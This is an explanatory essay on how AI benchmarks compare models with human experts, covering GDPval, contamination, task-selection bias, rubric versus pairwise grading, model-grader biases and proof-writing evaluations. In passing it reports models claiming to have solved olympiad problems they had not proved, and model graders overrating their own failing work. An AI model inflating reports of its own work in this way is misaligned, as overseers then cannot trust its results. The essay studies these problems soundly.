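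OpenAI then stopped giving this figure at its main launches. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports Elo ratings on GDPval-AA, a variant run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results of many pairings into a single scale. Claude Fable 5 has 1,759.6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 1,493.7. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means that its work would win about 81 per cent of the time. The ratings compare models with one another, so alone they don't show how any model compares with people. The results tables for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, don't include GDPval, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists its variant outside the company's main index.

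A win rate also counts all losses equally. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts judge how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks it had lost. These experts rated about 3 per cent of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a wrong diagnosis. Roughly another 26 per cent were unfit for use. The largest group was acceptable but weaker than the original expert's work, and in 23 per cent of the ratings the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's version. This suggests that many of the losses in 2025 were close calls or matters of taste.

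The paper also works out how much time a model might save. If an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the expert's review time, w the model's win rate, and H the time the expert needs without help. On the public set, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so T is about 360 minutes. The expert is therefore only 1.12 times faster with GPT-5, even though the model produces its deliverable 90 times faster than the expert does. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9 per cent and the same times, the expert would be about 2.3 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

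The GDPval paper acknowledges the benchmark's limits. GDPval has only 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, and all of them produce something on a computer. It excludes tasks that depend on a lot of tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The model gets one attempt at a precisely specified request and can't show a draft and revise it. The public set covers 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, but only 208 of 1,470 more specific tasks. Even a perfect score would therefore reflect performance on a fairly small part of what these occupations involve.

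### Questions already seen in training

The enormous amount of text used to train a language model may include the test, a problem researchers call contamination. A correct answer may then show only that the model has memorised the answer. Contamination usually biases a comparison in the model's favour, because the people in the reference group are seeing the questions for the first time.

Patel and colleagues chose licensed business cases partly for this reason, since publishers restrict access to the cases and solutions. They also searched several large public collections of training text and found no sign of the cases in the commonly used ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because AI companies also train on data that outsiders can't search.

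Even when a question is new to a model, the model's training data may have covered the subject. In finance, the models averaged 85.9 per cent on cases about real companies and 70.9 per cent on cases about invented ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the training data included public filings and financial press coverage of the real companies. The invented cases might also have been harder, and in six of the nine disciplines with enough questions to compare, the models scored at least as high on invented companies. If the suspicion is right, it's debatable whether the extra 15 points are a distortion, because an analyst who has followed a carmaker for years can also legitimately use knowledge that isn't in the case. But someone who wants help with a small private company should expect results closer to the lower figure.

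Testers can check for contamination more directly by writing new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected such results, so it built a second version using 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent. We can't attribute the whole 61-point drop to contamination, because the new set may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Testing security experts on both sets would help separate these explanations. If they did equally well on both, prior exposure would be the more likely cause of the model's drop.

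The requests and reference files for all 220 public GDPval tasks have been online since 2025, so developers could have trained later models on them, deliberately or not. This may account for part of the rise in scores from 47.6 to 84.9 per cent, but the published results don't show how much.

### Context stripped from the job

Professional work usually comes with a lot of unstated background. When a manager asks for "the usual report", the employee knows which report that is, who will read it, and which figure was disputed last time. To turn the job into a test, the task writer has to include the relevant background in the prompt and drop the rest.

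This helps the model, because the task writer has already worked out what matters, which is often a large part of the job. It can also take an advantage away from people, as with the accountants in Mercor's study, who had to close the books of a company they had never seen. GDPval partly avoids the second problem, because the human deliverables come from the experts' own work. But it has the first problem by design, since one of its reviewers had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete the task from the materials provided. That check is necessary for a fair test, but it favours the parts of a job that someone can hand to a stranger.

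Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the background matters by cutting the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment doesn't show how experts would have done with the shorter prompts. Someone new to the organisation might also have struggled, but the person who wrote the task would hardly have needed the missing details.

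In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI invites users to give the model a "messy, multi-part task", but describes GDPval as a test of "well-specified knowledge work". The model's score of 84.9 per cent on GDPval is therefore only weak evidence of how well it would do if it first had to find out what the client wanted.

Business cases include irrelevant detail and conflicting interests, which GDPval lacks, but the case writer has already gathered the facts and chosen the question. Patel and colleagues point out that the same decision in a real organisation often involves incomplete information, contested objectives and political constraints, and that somebody bears the consequences.

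### Tasks kept because models fail them

People who build benchmarks often discard tasks that current models solve, since a test that every model passes can't be used to distinguish between them. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses and track later progress, but it makes a comparison with people almost meaningless unless the builder corrects for it.

Suppose that a model and a human expert each attempt 100 tasks. Each solves 80, and their successes are independent, so whether the model solves a task tells you nothing about whether the expert will. On average, the results look like this:

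| | Expert solves | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Model fails | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The benchmark's builder now keeps only the 20 tasks in the second row. The model scores 0 per cent on them and the expert scores 80 per cent. The two scored equally on the full set, so the whole gap comes from the choice of tasks. If the builder had kept the 20 tasks that the expert failed, the scores would be reversed.

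In practice, the model's and the expert's successes are rarely independent, because some tasks are hard for everyone. If the expert solved only 10 of the 20 tasks the model failed and 70 of the 80 it solved, each would still have solved 80 in total. The filter would then produce a gap of 50 points instead of 80. The gap disappears only if the expert fails exactly the same tasks as the model.

Luck also distorts the results. If the model has an 80 per cent chance of solving any of the tasks on each attempt, its 20 failures were due to chance, and it would solve about 16 of them on a second try. Anyone who kept only those 20 tasks and tested the model again a month later would see its score rise from 0 to about 80 per cent, even though the model had not changed.

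In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (July 2026) used five medical scenarios that practising clinicians had written in their own specialties. One concerns a ruptured aortic aneurysm at a hospital with no vascular surgeon, and another pre-eclampsia in a woman with severe asthma who is expecting twins. A clinician wrote an ideal answer to each, which became a rubric of 25 to 62 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The researchers kept a task only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged below 0.60 on it.

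Averaged across the three models, scores on the five tasks were 0.38, 0.57, 0.53, 0.48 and 0.09. Across all five tasks, Claude averaged 0.47, GPT-5.4 0.38 and Gemini 0.37. These scores could hardly have been high, because the same results determined which tasks were kept. Reporting only that leading models score below 50 per cent on clinical reasoning would therefore be misleading. No clinicians attempted the tasks, so it is unknown whether a registrar would score 0.9 or 0.5.

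The filter also affects what Ismail and colleagues call their central finding. The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the trivial criteria but only 32 to 42 per cent of the critical ones, which they describe as an inversion of clinical priority. The 108 critical criteria carry about 70 per cent of the total weight, and the ten trivial ones carry just over 1 per cent. A task on which the models met most of the critical criteria would therefore usually have scored above 0.60 and been excluded, while their results on trivial criteria made almost no difference to whether a task was kept. Some of the contrast may well be real, but the filter would tend to produce a contrast even if there were no real difference.

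The pre-eclampsia scenario also has a large effect on the totals. Of the 108 critical criteria, there were 55 that no model met, and 33 of those came from this scenario. Without it, the number that no model met falls to 22 out of 70, or 31 per cent instead of 51.

Ismail and colleagues call the dataset small and deliberately difficult, state the threshold, and warn against drawing statistical conclusions from five tasks. The individual failures are still worth knowing about. In the pre-eclampsia case, all three models treated asthma as simply ruling out the blood-pressure drug labetalol, when the clinician wanted them to weigh its benefits against the risk to the patient's breathing. A doctor using these models could watch for that mistake regardless of how the researchers chose the other tasks.

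The paper cites a larger example of the same effect. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, includes a subset of 1,000 hard ones, chosen because models did badly on them. The best model in the original results scored 0.60 on the whole set and 0.32 on the hard subset. Both scores are accurate, but they would lead to very different claims about how good the model is.

Builders can use hard tasks and still make a fair comparison. They can report scores on all the tasks they collected as well as on the ones they kept, or ask experts to choose hard tasks instead of running models to find them. If they keep tasks because a model failed them, they can rerun that model on those tasks and report the new score. This removes the effect of bad luck on the first attempt, but not the effect of selecting tasks the model is weak at. To make a claim about people, they also need experts to attempt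 tasks from the full set, including those the models solved easily.

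## Grading open-ended work

A legal memo or an investment report has no answer key, so someone has to judge its quality. Most studies ask judges either to score each piece of work against a rubric or to pick the better of two pieces. The choice of method can change the result. When practising lawyers graded the same kind of model-written legal work both ways, their pairwise comparisons nearly always matched the order the researchers had intended, while their rubric scores did little better than chance.

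### From judgments to numbers

A rubric score is the points earned minus any deductions for faults, and it doesn't depend on how good other responses are. For example, a merger memo that earns six points for its analysis but loses three for citing a case that doesn't exist scores three.

A single pairwise comparison yields only a winner. Some studies, such as GDPval, simply report how often one side wins or ties. To place many pieces of work on one scale, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece a strength and assumes that:

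P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a, b and c are the strengths of memos A, B and C. Suppose judges prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four, and B to C in three out of four as well. Then exp(a) must be three times exp(b), so a is higher than b by ln 3, or about 1.10, and b is higher than c by the same amount. Only the differences matter, so we can set b to 0, which makes a 1.10 and c −1.10. The model then predicts that judges will prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time, since 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9. If they actually preferred A only 60 per cent of the time, a single scale would be a poor summary of their views.

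The scale also depends on who did the judging. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets of this kind and compared two common estimates of reliability. One, split-halves reliability, measures how closely two scales match when the judges are split into two groups and each group's choices are used to build a separate scale.

### Lawyers grading legal work both ways

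*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks, 16 from transactions and 14 from litigation. The tasks came from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and legal experts had already written a rubric for each. One task is to write a checklist for a share purchase, and another is to write counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief.

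To get work of known quality, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. The prompt set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A transactional lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating differences in quality and considered this one realistic. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level.

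The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and graded pro bono, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers, one from each level, against the rubric or compared them in pairs, but never both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
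|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Average win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the lawyers' combined judgments on a task put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 if they reverse it. Swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and random orders average zero. The win rate is based on individual judgments instead, and is the share of comparisons that the higher level won, with a tied rubric score counting as half.

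Pairwise comparison does much better on the first measure than on the second because pooling cancels out individual errors. Each pair of levels on each task received 17 judgments on average. If every lawyer independently had a 66.9 per cent chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 would choose it about 93 per cent of the time. The actual pooled judgments put 91 per cent of such pairs in the intended order. A benchmark with many graders can therefore get a good ranking from fairly unreliable judgments, but a partner who asks one colleague which of two memos is better can expect the right answer only 66.9 per cent of the time.

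Averaging scores from more lawyers reduces the effect of their disagreements, but it doesn't correct flaws in the rubric they all use. If the rubric doesn't reward what separates an excellent answer from a good one, the average score won't reflect that difference.

### Does the intended order measure legal quality?

These results show that pairwise comparison is better at recovering an order that a prompt created. To conclude that it is better at measuring legal quality, we must also assume that the order reflects legal quality and that the lawyers recovered it by recognising that quality.

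Length is the main reason for doubt. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, and a typical excellent answer was about twice as long as the intermediate one. Always picking the longer answer, which requires no legal knowledge, would have beaten every method in the study.

Yang and colleagues checked this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote its lower-level rival so that it was now the longer of the two, by about as many words as it had previously been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. To split the original advantage into a part due to length (L) and a part due to everything else (Q), they assumed that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts:

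50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0, so about 66 per cent of the advantage is associated with length. The estimate is rough, and the remainder could be from 6 to 57 per cent of the original advantage. It also can't separate bias toward length from sound judgment, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and Claude may have added useful analysis when it lengthened the weaker answers.

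The results by experience also cast doubt on the idea that the order reflects legal quality. Lawyers with up to seven years of practice chose the higher level about 74 per cent of the time, but those with 20 years or more chose it only 56 per cent of the time. One would expect the most experienced lawyers to be the best at recognising good legal work. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance, or those lawyers may have cared less about thoroughness and more about getting to the point.

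### Would better rubrics close the gap?

The rubrics in the study mostly failed to separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level answer got more points only slightly more often than it got fewer. In five rubrics they examined closely, 67 of 84 criteria concerned one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. Criteria that test judgment and nuance might therefore do better, but the study didn't include any.

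The results for model graders suggest that the design of the rubric matters a great deal. When GPT-5.4 scored the answers, it put only 37 per cent of the pairs of levels in the intended order, averaged over the three pairings. After the researchers removed the criteria that deduct points, this rose to 71 per cent, the same as when GPT-5.4 compared answers in pairs. The deductions are for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material, and GPT-5.4 had deducted more from the excellent answers than from the intermediate ones. If those deductions were correct, the excellent answers, which were longer, were more thorough but also contained more mistakes, and a supervising partner might well prefer the rubric's ranking to the intended one. Removing the deductions raised the figure for human graders only from 57 to 60 per cent.

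Better evidence that rubrics can be improved comes from finance. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write general guidance once, including which sources to accept and how to allocate points. One model then writes a rubric for each new question and researches the correct figures, and a model from a different company checks the figures by reopening the sources and recalculating. On one benchmark, the resulting rubrics matched 61 per cent of the experts' criteria, expected values included, compared with 33 per cent for the best of five simpler methods. The values matter because a criterion such as "states the company's debt ratio" gives a plausible wrong ratio the same credit as the correct one.

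Three analysts also compared the generated rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated rubrics overall. The company LinqAlpha led the project and the analysts worked in-house, so an outside panel would be more convincing. The study didn't test whether its rubrics would work better than pairwise comparison.

### The case for rubrics

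Even if pairwise comparison gives the better ranking, a rubric leaves a record that people can check. A lawyer who disputes a memo's score can find the criterion on which it lost points and argue about it. A pairwise verdict records only that somebody preferred the other memo. In the medical scenarios described earlier, the rubrics revealed that three models had ruled out labetalol too quickly.

Rubrics are also easier to reuse. A firm can score next year's model with this year's rubric, whereas a pairwise scale needs new comparisons for each model added. The firm can also set a minimum score or make certain criteria compulsory to judge whether a memo is safe to send, which a ranking can't show.

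Scoring each answer separately may also be harder to manipulate through style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that model graders had rated as the worse of a pair and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35 per cent of the pairwise preferences but 9 per cent of the preferences implied by separate scores from 1 to 7. In another test, graders were supposed to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. Pairwise graders called a tie in 2 to 7 per cent of cases, while separate scoring gave identical marks in 85 to 93 per cent.

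The four graders in those tests were Llama and Qwen models that are now old, and the researchers used a simple scale rather than a rubric. Yang and colleagues tested eight newer models as graders, and all eight recovered the intended order better with pairwise comparison than with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89.0 per cent of the time in pairs but only 46.5 per cent with the rubric. The two findings are compatible because putting answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to any difference between them, and in the legal study quality, length and style all favoured the same answer.

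### How closely judges agree

Inter-rater agreement is easy to overstate, because two judges will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two examiners each mark the same 100 memos as pass or fail:

| | Second examiner passes | Second examiner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First examiner fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 memos. But if each had passed 80 memos at random, they would both pass a given memo 64 per cent of the time and both fail it 4 per cent of the time, so they would agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the examiners achieved:

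κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If the examiners had each passed half the memos and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.6. So 80 per cent agreement can reflect quite different amounts of shared judgment.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model graders and found a large gap between raw agreement and kappa. On a popular set of chatbot answers, one grader agreed with people 85 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, since 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and a chance rate of one third. The two figures also probably describe different sets of comparisons, because the 85 per cent leaves out those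 that people called ties, while kappa seems likely to include them.

High agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. Two examiners who both reward a confident tone will agree and make the same mistakes. In the legal study, when more than one lawyer scored the same answer with the rubric, their agreement was moderate (0.442, where 1 is perfect), yet the rubric scores hardly recovered the intended order.

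Graders who often disagree can still produce a good ranking when their choices are pooled. Two lawyers making the same pairwise choice between levels picked the same one only 55.3 per cent of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. Two people who independently choose the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time would agree about as often (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). The lawyers had little in common beyond a slight lean towards the higher level, but this was enough to make the pooled ranking nearly perfect.

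### Checking a model grader against people

Expert time is expensive, so many benchmarks use a model as the grader. Developers usually validate the grader by measuring how often it agrees with a person and comparing this with how often two people agree. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) did this in *sudo L7* for a benchmark from the company Surge AI that tests whether coding agents can work like staff engineers, who are senior enough to handle vague and risky requests.

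Engineers at staff level or above wrote the benchmark's 60 tasks and 1,287 rubric criteria. In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file. A good answer also warns that deploying the fix could replace the load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, reads the agent's work, runs the code and marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in November 2026, passed 52.2 per cent of its attempts. "Staff engineer" refers to the people who wrote the tasks and criteria, and the leaderboard includes no human scores.

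To test model graders, the researchers compared three of them with a reference engineer on five tasks that a second engineer also marked:

| | Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | Same preferred attempt (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 |

On individual criteria, the models agreed with the reference engineer as often as the second engineer did. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The 293 verdicts come from only five tasks, and the second engineer's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 92 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra's 9 out of 15, the plausible range is 32 to 84 per cent. When the model graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which may have increased their agreement with the models and with each other.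 GPT-6 Sol, which grades the benchmark, wasn't one of the three model graders. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal comparison that used the same human labels, but they don't publish its agreement rate.

The study also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If each judge passed three quarters of the criteria, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time by chance, and the 85 per cent agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.6. Small disagreements matter more for whole attempts, because each task has about six criteria that an attempt must meet to pass, and a different verdict on just one can change the result.

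A grader that does well on one kind of work may do badly on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 graders at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth on a set in which one answer was objectively correct. In the legal study, GPT-5.4's pairwise rankings had a correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' rankings. Anyone using a model to grade tax advice therefore needs to check its grades against those of tax advisers, even if it agrees well with software engineers.

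### Length, position and self-preference

A model grader that favours longer answers will overrate wordy models. Recent evidence on this bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the grader's verdict for any of their 21 models, though they tried only one grading prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length more directly, using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of its five graders preferred the expanded answers, Claude tended to prefer the shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five correctly chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Testers therefore need to measure both the size and the direction of the bias for the grader they use.

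Position bias is easier to measure. Researchers can show the grader each pair of answers in both orders and count how often it picks the answer in a given position, which should be half the time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19. Qwen also gave the same verdicts when Norman's team repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.992, so repeating a judgment in the same order wouldn't have exposed its bias.

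Testers can reduce position bias by having the grader compare each pair of answers in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts conflict. Rubric grading avoids this bias because the grader sees one answer at a time.

Rubrics don't prevent self-preference, the tendency of a model grader to overrate its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark its own failing code as passing as it was to do so for failing code from unrelated models. That was the extreme case, and GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader overall, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several models'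 votes reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and pairwise comparison made it worse.

Some apparent self-preference is legitimate, because a strong model's own answer may be the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference was legitimate, and that harmful self-preference appeared mainly when the grader had failed the task itself.

A model that can't solve a problem will struggle to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout had favoured its own wrong answers 35.3 per cent of the time, just 6.5 percentage points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Only about half of the findings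 from the earlier experiments that the researchers repeated remained statistically significant.

The same problem may account for some of GPT-5's twentyfold figure. A model that programs well fails mostly on hard problems, where bugs are difficult to spot, while weaker models also fail on easy ones. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty, so it is probably real but smaller than the reported ratios suggest. Self-preference is a particular risk when a study compares a model's work with a person's, because a model grader may share habits and blind spots with the model but not with the person.

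### Why removing names is often not enough

Researchers try to prevent favouritism by hiding who wrote each piece, but style can reveal the author. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify who wrote a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written texts in English. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though no model got above 35 per cent for texts from eight other developers. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 per cent of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous conference reviews.

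Pombal and colleagues found that a grader's preference for its own output was related to how well it recognised that output, so hiding the names gives only limited protection against this bias. However, a model that can identify an author when asked won't necessarily do so while grading, or change its verdict if it does.

People vary widely in how well they can tell AI text from human text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators did so with 87.6 per cent accuracy over about 9,000 examples. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes several professional groups who did little better than guessing. Eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows couldn't tell which application statements a model had written, and 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of the AI texts and 64 per cent of the human ones. Many of these studies are small. Practice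 may explain the difference, since someone who reads model output every day learns to recognise its patterns, while a surgeon may never have had a reason to.

Researchers can hide some clues by giving every piece the same layout. They could also have a model rewrite everything in one style, but Desai and colleagues found that this only partly conceals a human author. Rewriting would also erase real differences in how well people write. Researchers can easily ask graders afterwards which piece they thought a machine had written, so that readers can at least see how blind the comparison was.

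## Telling sound reasoning from a good answer

A high mark in mathematics can reflect a correct answer, a valid written argument, a sound process behind the argument, or an ability that carries over to new problems. A school fraction problem is enough to show how these differ.

Suppose a teacher asks three pupils to simplify 16/64. Ann crosses out the two sixes and writes 1/4. Her answer is correct but her argument is invalid, because crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Ben also crosses out the sixes, but because the teacher wants to see working, he writes that 16 divides both numbers. His written argument is valid, though it isn't how he got the answer. Carla actually divides both numbers by 16, because she knows her sixteen times table. But she is stuck on 34/85, where the common factor is 17, so her sound reasoning about one fraction doesn't carry over to another.

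The teacher can catch Ann by reading her working. She would have to watch Ben solve the problem to catch him, and give Carla another fraction to discover her limits. People who grade language models face the same difficulties. Mathematics is a good subject for studying these difficulties because experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid, and a computer can sometimes check it.

### Right answers and invalid proofs

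By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human contestants on the AIME, an American competition that asks only for final numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires a full argument for every answer. They began testing within hours of the problems' release.

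Eleven models tried each problem four times. Four judges with experience of national olympiad teams or team selection marked the solutions, with two independently marking each problem out of seven. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged two points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Even the top scores may be too high, because three of the four best models came out after the problems were public, and the judges marked all four without full anonymity.

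Flawed logic was the most common error. The models often checked a pattern on a few small numbers and asserted that it always held, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Guessing from a pattern can work well when only the final number counts. QwQ made the opposite mistake on one problem, correctly deducing that every even number satisfied the condition but then giving the single number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for a clearly marked final answer.

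The models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution. Model graders were little help in spotting the failures, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. Self-preference doesn't explain this, because o3-mini inflated QwQ's scores even more, giving it 23.8 points against the judges' 1.2.

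Those scores are now out of date, and so are most tests that check only the answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions with known answers, compiled by 49 mathematicians. After five models had tried each question once, 41 remained unsolved. Twenty runs by each of three models reduced that to 16, and three runs by each of two slower, more powerful models reduced it to two. By then a question could have had up to 71 attempts. Someone with the answer key can pick out a single correct attempt, but a mathematician working on an open question would have to find it by reading the arguments.

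### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI wrote complete proofs for the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that solving those particular five revealed little about what models could do.

Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems the models solved 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the one they didn't solve 50, a rating he had given only two other olympiad problems since 2000. Other AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes formal proofs, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A problem rated 35 or 45 could have shown whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof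 or overtaken it, but the 2025 olympiad didn't have one.

The proofs contained few surprises. On the problem rated 25, substituting different numbers, especially primes, into the given condition leads most of the way to the solution, and both models did this. The problem people found easiest was more revealing and concerns lines covering a triangle of points. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller version of the same triangle. The models proved this step with paragraphs of algebra. Their argument was valid, but they seem to have reached it quite differently from a student who draws the picture.

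Epoch AI's case is convincing on difficulty but weaker on whether anyone could rely on a model's proofs. Each company's model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a year when most of the models in *Proof or Bluff?* had failed to complete even one. Epoch AI accepts that this was a real gain in reliability.

### First Proof

Olympiad problems are short, self-contained and written for teenagers. The First Proof project, whose second round was discussed earlier, uses problems from mathematicians' own research. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions in *First Proof* that they had already answered with proofs of roughly five pages or less. They kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions. They set no rules about human help and didn't formally grade the results.

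Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own trials, and that outside groups added only one more. OpenAI's unreleased model apparently solved five and Google's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. It is unclear how much of this the models did alone. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI at first believed that it had solved a sixth problem, but changed its mind after experts examined the proof.

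In the second round, which produced the June 2026 results, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the tests themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another mathematician checked. The contributors also tried the problems on several current models, and the organisers dropped two candidate problems because the models found published results that more or less answered them. The four AI systems then had 24 hours to work on the ten final problems without human input. Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work.

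Thirty specialists refereed the solutions under random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, with two or three referees for each. Besides the two passing grades, essentially flawless and minor revisions, they could call for major revisions or reject a solution. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without a second review. The editors' final verdicts give these totals:

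| System | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering Problem 6. It relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved that problem unaided, so Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. A technical fault also corrupted part of Momus's run. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as six or seven out of ten because some answers were close to the line between passing and failing.

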